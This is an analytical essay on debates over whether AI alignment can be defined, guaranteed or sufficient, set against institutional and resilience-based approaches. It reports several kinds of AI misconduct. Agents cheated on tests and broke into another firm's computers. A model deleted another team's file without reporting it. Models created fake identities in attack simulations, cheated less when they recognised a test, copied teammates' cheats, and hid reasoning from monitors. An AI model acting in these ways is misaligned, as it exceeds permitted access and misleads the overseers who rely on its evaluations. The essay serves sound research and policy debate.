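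### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument into a general view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but only as fast as people could reorganise their work. Inventing a method, building a product and getting organisations to adopt it are separate stages, and adoption can take decades. Safety is one reason for the delay. A sepsis detection tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, the tool missed two-thirds of cases.

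Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who fear superintelligence assume very capable systems will inevitably become powerful, and so rely on giving those systems good aims. Their own approach is to stop capability from turning into power. The insurer, for instance, could give its system access to claims files but not bank accounts, make every refusal reversible, and stop the system automatically if refusals double in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because research might yet show that the chance of it is zero. They also expect organisations to give a system serious responsibilities only after it has done well with minor ones.

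Much of this depends on AI never becoming far more capable than people who have AI to help them. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If it did, they could be proved wrong, and the people who are supposed to supervise AI would be less dependable, particularly if AI were better at persuasion.

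*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted its writers' economic argument but thought the dangers of AI justified extraordinary government action, such as barring companies from selling products that are too dangerous. The paper calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It argues that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such bottleneck and competitors can match the best models within months. It therefore recommends focusing on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, by strengthening the defences of hospitals, schools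 and power grids.

The essay also makes some large concessions. An attacker can misuse a new model at once, without waiting for it to be widely adopted. The authors do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they allow that restricting access might help for a short time. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience and that the American federal government is not known for competence at the work resilience requires. This is a serious difficulty for a view that relies mainly on institutions for safety.

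### What goes with the model into every setting

The email example works because the user supplies the harmful purpose, but it works less well for faults that nobody asked for. Suppose the insurer's model tends to invent a policy clause when it cannot find one. A pharmacy and a law firm that use the same model will have the same trouble, and an invented clause is hardly ever acceptable outside fiction. Each firm could add its own checks, but the developer could also fix the model once for all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to fix the model. They oppose concentrating AI in a few companies partly because attackers could exploit a weakness in one popular model across every product that relies on it.

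Safeguards outside the model also have to keep up with it. A clerk can properly check twenty refused claims a day, but if the system refuses twenty thousand, she must either read a small sample or approve the refusals unread. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and expect that, if a person must approve every decision, either the approval will become a formality or a less safe competitor will win the business. Their automatic cut-offs are fast enough, but they respond only to what somebody thought to measure. A cut-off that trips when refusals double will not trip if the system refuses the usual number of claims but refuses the wrong people.

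Gradual adoption has a similar weakness, because it assumes that a system's conduct on minor tasks predicts its conduct on major ones. A system that behaves well only while people are testing it would pass every trial. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can tackle partly by examining a model's internal workings. That examination is technical alignment research, so their defences outside the model partly depend on it. Korinek and Balwit saw a similar problem in 2022 and wanted society to impose rules directly on AI systems, as well as on their operators. They thought this would matter more as systems took over more decisions.

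Other critics reject the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that "normal" is the wrong name for the view if it allows that machines could, within a few decades, replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor had already replied to part of this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explaining that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

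The institutional critics have also moved closer to the people they criticise. Raji and Kapoor contributed to the 2025 safety report that Dobbe attacked, and Kapoor and Narayanan contributed to its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation and called for a broad range of defences, of which alignment is "only one part". They put resilience at the centre because they consider it the most neglected.

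They also plan to gather evidence on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a sudden leap. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends their framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. This condition matters because a sudden leap could leave institutions too little time to adapt.

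## The argument that alignment cannot be defined, guaranteed or sufficient

Most of the institutional critics want engineers to keep improving models while everyone else does more. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026), a computer scientist, disputes that engineers could ever finish aligning AI. He cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose call to stop AI development until the alignment problem is solved implies that researchers could solve it once and move on. He argues that alignment has no definite meaning, that nobody could guarantee it even if it did, and that a society could be seriously harmed even if every AI system in it were aligned. The impossibility proofs are the most striking part of this case, but they establish less than some of the simpler arguments.

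### Whether alignment means anything definite

Großmann imagines that an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Anyone judging the system at the time would probably have called it aligned, because it did what its users wanted and nobody could foresee any harm. If transformers later did terrible damage, the system would have been misaligned all along if "misaligned" covered every system with bad effects. That verdict might change again a century later, since nobody has said how long to wait before judging.

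If engineers call a system misaligned whenever something goes wrong, misalignment cannot explain the failure. The claim that misalignment causes accidents becomes true by definition, and no accident could ever show that a system was aligned but unlucky. Appealing to intentions doesn't help much, because people can describe almost any regrettable result afterwards as unintended. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known at the time. Engineers have to define the target before they see the outcome. An aligned system can then cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one can happen to cause none.

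Choosing the target is harder. Großmann mentions researchers who in 2016 tried to remove sexism from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to represent the meanings of words. They removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", and they had to decide for themselves which was a stereotype. Ignorance of the facts also causes trouble. An AI system might help a drug company improve how a protein binds, which is harmless, but the same help could become dangerous if a new pathogen appears that depends on nearly the same binding.

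People's values also change, sometimes because of the systems themselves, an effect that Großmann calls performative target shift. Suppose a bank wants its AI assistant to handle money as customers think it should, and surveys them every year. At first, nearly all of them want to approve each transfer. The assistant's suggestions are good, approving them becomes a nuisance, and after three years most customers are happy for it to move their savings without asking. The assistant counts as aligned in every survey, but partly because using it has changed what customers want.

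Alignment can still be meaningful despite these objections. People disagree about traffic law and legislatures keep changing it, yet a court can usually decide whether a driver was speeding on a particular day. A dated set of rules gives engineers a similar target. Großmann accepts that engineers can in principle test a system against such rules. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* argues, like LaCroix, that nobody can solve alignment permanently, but still calls for the best techniques available. A reader of that essay replied that most societies already have a workable rule: adults may do as they like unless they harm others. The reader added that AI companies' usage policies largely follow it. The rule is useful, although many political arguments are about what counts as harm. Großmann finds it more plausible to align AI with the results of a fair process than with one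 correct set of values, though people would then have to agree on what is fair.

The bank's customers are a harder case. With a dated target, the bank could detect the drift by comparing the assistant's conduct with the rules of three years earlier, or its customers with people who never used the assistant. But these comparisons would not show whether the customers had learned to trust a good adviser or had stopped paying attention. Großmann is right that nobody can align a system with human values once and for all, but his heading, that alignment is "not well-defined", is too strong for a system with a stated target.

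### Why no program can check every other program

Once there is a target, people would like a test that shows whether a system will always meet it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) proves that no completely general test for harm can exist. The proof builds on Alan Turing's work on whether programs halt, or finish instead of running forever.

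No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt. If such a forecaster existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the forecaster on its own code and does the opposite. It would loop forever if the forecast was that it would halt, and halt if the forecast was that it would run forever, so the forecaster would be wrong either way. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare the forecaster to a library catalogue that is supposed to list which books will have sequels. One author looks up her own book and does the opposite of what the entry predicts.

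Alfonseca and colleagues extended Turing's result about halting to harm. If a checker could correctly determine whether any program will ever hurt anyone, it could also be used to determine whether any program halts. To test a puzzle-solving program, for example, someone could put it inside a larger program that runs the puzzle-solver on a sealed computer and opens the floodgates of a dam when it finishes. The puzzle-solver cannot hurt anyone by itself, so the larger program does harm if and only if the puzzle-solver halts. Checking the larger program for harm would therefore show whether the puzzle-solver halts. The same method works for every program, and Turing proved that no checker can determine whether every program halts, so the harm checker cannot exist either.

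Henry Rice's 1953 theorem covers almost any question about what programs do, as long as some programs have the property in question and others lack it. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies the theorem to alignment.

Strictly, these results apply only to machines with unlimited memory. Agarwal notes that they don't cover today's language models, because those handle a limited amount of text with limited numerical precision. In principle, one could test such a model on every possible input, but even a forty-character message, at eight bits per character, can take 2³²⁰ forms, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some methods check many inputs at once, but Agarwal cites a proof that checking even simple properties of simple networks is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely assumed, no method can solve every case quickly.

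Melo and colleagues accept the theorems but stress that the results are about *arbitrary* programs. Nobody can write a checker that works for every possible program, but engineers choose which programs to write. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, an essay that raises the concern that alignment may be impossible, points out that people build reliable calculators even though no program can decide in general whether another program will behave like one. Programmers of aircraft software commonly forbid loops without a fixed limit. They don't need to solve the halting problem, because they write only programs that they can show will halt.

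Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They acknowledge that engineers have verified software for tasks such as train scheduling, but think such restrictions would be useless for a superintelligence, which would take in the state of the whole world and be able to run any program. They assume this without proving it, and a system that can run any program could still run each one with a time limit. They may be right that anything flexible enough to help with epidemics and poverty would be too complicated to verify, but that does not follow from the halting problem. They also admit that people use billions of unproven programs every day without disaster, though they doubt this luck would continue with a superintelligence.

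Melo and colleagues suggest taking any model that is guaranteed to halt and having a second program judge each output. If the judge rejects an output, the machine gives a safe stock answer instead. The model itself does not have to be verified, because the machine as a whole cannot produce anything the judge would reject. They call writing the judge the main difficulty. A judge that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1 is easy to write, but one that recognises harm is much harder. Großmann gives the example of a model that builds a secure chat application and is forbidden to attack software. The model detects a flaw in a popular code library and works around it. The code is harmless, but the odd workaround may show an attacker where the flaw is.

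### What finite tests can miss

Agarwal also makes an argument about testing that would hold however powerful computers became. Its numerical example can be pictured as two smoke alarms. The rules require an alarm to sound whenever smoke exceeds 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. One alarm sounds above 0.04 and complies, while the other sounds only above 0.06 and does not. An inspector who tests both at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets identical results. More tests make the gaps between tested levels smaller, but *n* tests always leave one gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide. If the required threshold falls inside that gap, the inspector must risk either passing a bad alarm or failing a good one.

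Agarwal concludes that a certification method can do any two of the following but not all three: run quickly, never pass a bad system, and never fail a good one. To illustrate, Agarwal trained a small network to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square of inputs, then applied a fast method that never certifies anything falsely. The method certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square but was inconclusive for regions covering 64 per cent or more.

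An inspector can check a smoke alarm without smoke by taking off the cover and reading the setting. Similarly, the argument about gaps applies only to people who judge a system by its outputs, and a mathematical proof is more than a long series of tests. But a language model has billions of settings rather than a single dial, and the NP-hardness applies to reading them. Relying on examples alone can also require a very large number of them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, proved that adding one component to certain circuits can make the number of examples needed for certification grow exponentially with the size of the input.

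The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that researchers cannot know how a model has interpreted its goals until it misbehaves. Suppose a model learns to tell people the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Before that date, it would pass the same tests as a model that had simply learned to tell the truth. The date has passed, but the example works with any later date, and infinitely many misaligned interpretations will fit any set of tests. Arvan concludes that society should rely on the methods it uses with people, such as policing and social pressure.

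This argument proves too much, because it would also undermine ordinary predictions. All the evidence that bread is nourishing also fits the theory that bread is nourishing only until next Friday, a kind of puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous in the 1950s. People still eat bread because they know roughly why it nourishes them and have no reason to expect a change on Friday. Arvan's remedy has the same weakness, since everything we know about punishment also fits the theory that it will stop working tomorrow. A more modest version of the argument survives. If a model, unlike bread, can detect a test, researchers have an ordinary reason to worry that it will behave differently outside the test, a worry that would otherwise be far-fetched.

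### Rare failures and conditional guarantees

Großmann argues against settling for approximate alignment, even though nobody expects surgeons to be perfect, because rare failures add up. With a billion daily uses, a model that fails once in ten million uses would fail about a hundred times a day, and one that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time would fail a million times. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the failures in the remaining 0.1 per cent are more informative than the score. Großmann adds that failures could spread if systems copy themselves, and that competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of alignment.

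Whether a hundred failures a day is acceptable depends on what goes wrong. A hundred bad recipes hardly matter, while a hundred wrong doses of medicine matter a great deal. The fair comparison for the doses is with doctors, who also make mistakes. Even one failure is too many if it opens a dam. The average can also mislead because copies of the same model have the same weaknesses, so an average of a hundred failures a day might mean none for a year and then 36,500 in an afternoon.

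Very low failure rates are also hard to establish. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and infers that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million without a failure. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower than that takes about three million miles without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that a chatbot fails less than once in ten million uses takes about thirty million faultless tests. The tests also have to resemble real use. If other drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them, the earlier miles are no longer a good guide to how often the car will fail.

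Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want proofs as well as tests. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a mathematical model of how a system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it won't. They hope for progress like that made in bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

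Großmann objects that such guarantees depend on the specification and the world model. They do, but every engineering guarantee is conditional. A bridge will carry its rated load only if the ground is as firm as the survey found. A guarantee about an AI system is useful only if someone can write a good enough world model, which is much easier for a power grid controller than for a chatbot with millions of users. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that guarantees could cover only parts of a system.

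ARIA, a British government research agency, has backed this approach with £59 million. Its programme first aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026, Ammann was writing in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis, that timely international agreement had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity because AI had advanced faster than it expected. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an American military research programme showed a decade ago that verification can make software meaningfully secure, and AI may now make verification faster and cheaper. These proofs would cover the software that AI systems write more than the AI systems themselves. Ammann expects trust to depend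 increasingly on the specifications, which people would still have to check.

Großmann is right that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will be aligned in every situation. He accepts that engineers can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions, so his heading "not solvable" again overstates his argument. The lack of a guarantee would not surprise some alignment researchers. A reader who commented on *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* had given up on guarantees of safety long ago and thought most of the field had too.

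### Aligned models in a misaligned organisation

The claim that alignment would not be sufficient has some experimental support. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single AI models with groups of copies of the same model. They chose 12 tasks in which behaving ethically tended to cost money, and mainly used Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow its constitution.

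Ten of the tasks asked for business advice, and Shen and colleagues based each on a real case of a US federal agency acting against a company. One imaginary client was a regional bank that wanted bigger profits. The lender in the real case had pursued them by discriminating against borrowers. In the groups, copies of the model played managers, specialists and interns, and emailed one another before one of them wrote the proposal. The single model got a list of the roles and had to simulate the discussion itself. Another AI model graded the proposals for business value and ethics, using standards adapted from the constitution. The remaining tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and the false ones tended to get more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

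With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better than the single model on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, the single model scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Single models refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from groups gave the single model's proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the groups' proposals 0.38.

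The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers divided up the tasks, and copies with a narrow job, such as searching the web, seldom considered the ethics of the whole proposal. When other copies objected by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, a copy that had developed a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

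This doesn't quite show that aligned parts can make a misaligned whole. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites establishes that the individual models were perfectly aligned, and a model that approves a plan to spread misinformation has hardly followed its constitution. Shen and colleagues also found that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. These figures show how far the groups fell behind on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

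| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The two OpenAI models in the study showed no general gap. Training individual models better therefore helps a good deal, but not reliably. Developers who will use models in groups need to test them in groups.

Großmann makes a better case with an example in which no model is at fault. Public bodies rely on the effort of writing to them to limit how many people do it. If a town council invites comments on a new road, forty thousand residents may each ask an AI assistant to write one. Every comment is lawful, accurate and just what the resident wanted, but the planning office has four staff and cannot read them all. No assistant could detect the problem from its own conversation, and few residents would want theirs to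 refuse. The council has to change how it takes comments, and Großmann wants developers to help in such cases.

A defender may object that alignment research is meant to prevent catastrophes, not smaller harms such as backlogs in planning offices. Großmann answers that nobody can identify all the catastrophes in advance in a complex society. That is true, but it gives no reason to think that many small harms will combine into a catastrophe. The claim that alignment is insufficient still stands. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a version of it, saying that technical solutions will not be enough unless people adopt them worldwide.

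Großmann still calls alignment "an important form of risk control", but thinks it should complement political and institutional measures, which he fears people will put off while they wait for a complete solution. He wants developers to consider a model's effects on society during training and to keep monitoring those effects after release.

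## The defence of technical alignment

Defenders of technical alignment can accept Großmann's conclusion that their work should complement political and institutional measures, but they reject the suggestion that it distracts from politics. They argue that a public authority could not safely use AI without technical alignment, that alignment researchers never claimed to settle political questions, and that regulators depend on the tests these researchers produce.

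### Why a public authority would need it

Suppose a citizens' assembly wins the power to decide how its city uses AI. It allows an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using other software, to organise repairs in public housing, provided that the agent deals with emergencies first and never opens tenants' medical files. If the agent opens the files anyway because they help it close cases sooner, the assembly had the power to decide, but its decision was not carried out. A judge can order the city to fix this, but someone still has to know how to make the agent follow the rules.

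Real agents do overstep in ways nobody wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's computers to cheat on a test, although no one had told them to. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), discusses the incident. It also cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that at least one in six successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating.

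The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the necessity argument in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), writing that if people solve alignment "in the relevant senses", the rest becomes easy, and if they don't, the rest is impossible or worse. Cases like the housing agent support only the second claim. The insurance system that blamed slow leaks was aligned with the company's managers and still failed its customers. Solving alignment would make the rest easy only if the relevant senses included alignment with the customers, which is most of what the critics are asking for.

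The argument also depends on the public wanting to use the system. Cugurullo wanted citizens to be able to refuse a use of AI, and an assembly that bans agents from its housing offices needs inspectors to enforce the ban more than it needs alignment researchers. Defenders can answer that one city's ban doesn't restrain agents run by others. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents. He has an interest in this conclusion, since his company would like to supply that AI. But a city that defended itself this way would need the defending system to follow its instructions.

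### A deliberately narrow definition

Critics often accuse alignment researchers of treating a political problem as an engineering one. Researchers who follow Paul Christiano can reply that he deliberately separated out the engineering problem. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano called an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants ...". His definition covers getting a system to try to do the right thing, but not working out which thing is right.

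Because the definition uses the word "trying", an aligned system can still make mistakes. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted. Knowing more about H would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An aligned system can also overlook a side effect, make a moral mistake, or build an unaligned system by accident.

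This answers one of Großmann's objections, since a bad result no longer proves misalignment. But it is easier to check which fruit arrived than what the assistant was trying to do, and Christiano admitted that it is unclear how to apply words such as "motive" to an AI system. He thought it was a mistake to assume that a system wants whatever its training rewarded, because evolution optimised humans for reproduction, yet people do not simply try to have as many descendants as possible.

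Christiano kept the definition narrow for practical reasons. He thought a broader one would include many problems that were much less urgent and probably needed quite different techniques. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution, made a similar division in a lecture, *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). He called the non-technical parts of the problem crucially important, then set them aside to concentrate on the technical part.

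Christiano's definition defends individual researchers better than it defends the field. A heart surgeon does not deny that kidneys matter, but a hospital that hired only heart surgeons would neglect some patients. The definition cannot show that society is dividing its money and attention sensibly between technical and political work.

The boundary has also moved since 2018. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, in which a system tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, in which it holds to general principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. Goal alignment is close to Christiano's definition. But when Pachocki discusses the long-term importance of alignment, he generally means value alignment, and he wants AI to act with honesty, integrity and love for humanity. Somebody has to decide what love for humanity requires when two groups of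 humans want incompatible things. A company that trains its models for value alignment has taken on that normative question, so it can't cite Christiano to show that it leaves the question to others.

### Tests that regulators can use

Defenders also say that people cannot enforce rules about AI unless they can find out what AI systems do. After the July incident, CNAS proposed that the American government extend its oversight to powerful models that companies use internally before releasing them. It also wanted companies to report serious incidents and the government to give more money to its testing centre, which gets about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). These proposals depend on technical work, because a company cannot report an incident it failed to detect.

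AISI shows what a public body can do with good tests. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a company network that its designers had secured rather than made deliberately vulnerable. A legislature that wanted to restrict models with this ability would need a test like this to determine which models the restriction covered.

Measuring what a model can do depends on whether it cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a task may appear to have solved a hard problem, misleading anyone who relies on the result. Testers at NIST, the American standards agency, search the records of agents' work for cheating and have people confirm each case, but warn that they may still miss some. *Hack-Verifiable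 Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this problem by planting opportunities to cheat in ordinary computing tasks, so that software can automatically detect whether an agent takes one.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is fairly encouraging about monitoring. In 25 of the incidents, an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five it took active steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could catch all the incidents "if applied".

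That condition matters because researchers who build a monitor cannot make a company use it or share what it records. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the New York legislator Alex Bores, who says that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

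### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

Defenders of technical alignment need to show that their research changes how models behave. Some of the best evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking by 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that an agent might tamper with the scoring, reach the goal in a way that undermines it, or cross a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

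| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The individual figures are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But uncertainty of that size cannot explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

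Cheating rates differ widely between language models, even those from one company, and defenders can take this as evidence that technique matters. The news site CyberScoop reports that in AISI's own tests, cheating was not related to how capable a model was, and the researchers suspected that the differences came from developers' training and alignment techniques. This also means poor training can make cheating worse. These comparisons are not controlled experiments, since the models differ in many other ways.

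A political critic can read the same table as a record of companies' choices. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates, while other companies released models that cheated in more than half of their runs. The other companies may have spent too little on the problem, or known about it and released the models anyway. They may also have lacked methods that their rivals chose to keep secret.

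Both readings can be right. A law can make a careless company use a good technique only if somebody has developed one. The table also does not rank companies on overall safety. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

Clearer instructions can also change behaviour. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its chess ability, but left a powerful chess program where Astra could use it. Astra used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what a player can work out by its own thinking, and Astra used the program in none of five games. The second sample is small, but Hoang is probably right that some apparent cheating comes from vague instructions. Vague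 instructions hardly excuse Astra's failure to disclose the program, though. People who write rules can't anticipate every loophole, so Efroni is studying whether a warning against cheating prevents kinds of cheating it doesn't mention.

### What the laboratories admit

People inside the laboratories are less confident than the best scores might suggest. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. In September 2026 he said, as Axios reported, that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to do so. The same week, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed for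 much longer.

Pachocki describes a weakness in each of the main training methods. Rewarding a model for following a written specification works well on average but can fail in situations that training did not cover. The agents in the July incident obeyed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of their other training. Developers can instead train a model on text chosen to encourage good conduct, but if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it may learn to bend its principles to reach them.

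Because neither method is dependable, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring. Its models write out their reasoning before they act, and the company tries not to reward or punish what they write there. Training then gives a model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention from the monitors that check its reasoning. Pachocki says this monitoring is becoming less reliable because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing their reasoning down.

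Different tests can also give different impressions of the same model. Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Three weeks later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In some simulations, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers. AISI had turned off the filters that would normally block such attacks so it could see what the model would attempt. Both claims may be true, since a model can improve on average and still get worse in one kind of situation, which a regulator would want to know about.

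Models are also starting to behave differently when they know they are being tested, which is the part of Arvan's argument that survived criticism. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs of a scenario that tempted it to do so. When one extra line said that the scenario belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, Fable 5.2's low rate in Gray Swan's test may partly reflect an ability to recognise tests.

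AI agents that behave well alone may still misbehave in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent cheated if the teammate's cheat had succeeded. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen any earlier work. Shen and colleagues had already found that groups of models could behave worse than single ones, and Vaid identifies one way this can happen.

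Defenders of technical alignment can fairly reply that an unsolved problem is a reason for more research. The laboratories' admissions are evidence that the work is necessary, but they also weaken the argument that regulators can already rely on it.

### The same tools in a censor's hands

Critics can also grant that alignment research succeeds and ask who benefits. A system that reliably does what its operator wants will serve any operator. For example, the methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026) make this argument from inside the field in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*.

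They show how this works at each stage of building a model. A developer can remove a subject from the training data, which is expensive but thorough, because a model cannot repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies the information later. Rewarding the opinions the developer wants in later training costs less, though users may find ways round it. Adding hidden instructions when people use the model costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately, but it does not change what the model knows.

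Governments and companies already do some of this. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that China's internet regulator makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse. About half of those prompts reportedly concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also describe Elon Musk's public promise to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model, Grok.

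Obedience could be even more dangerous in AI systems that act. A governor who wants to remove his opponents from the electoral register needs hundreds of clerks, some of whom would refuse, while others would leak the order to a newspaper. An obedient AI system could do the job overnight, and by Christiano's definition it would be aligned with the governor. A single bad order can do more damage as such systems become more capable.

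Defenders can answer that alignment does not have to mean obedience. OpenAI's chain of command already includes safety rules that users cannot override, and Pachocki wants models to keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them. Limits like these would stop a governor who was only a customer. But a governor who could force the developer to change the rules, or a developer who agreed with him, could remove them, because the training that makes a model refuse an order can also make it comply.

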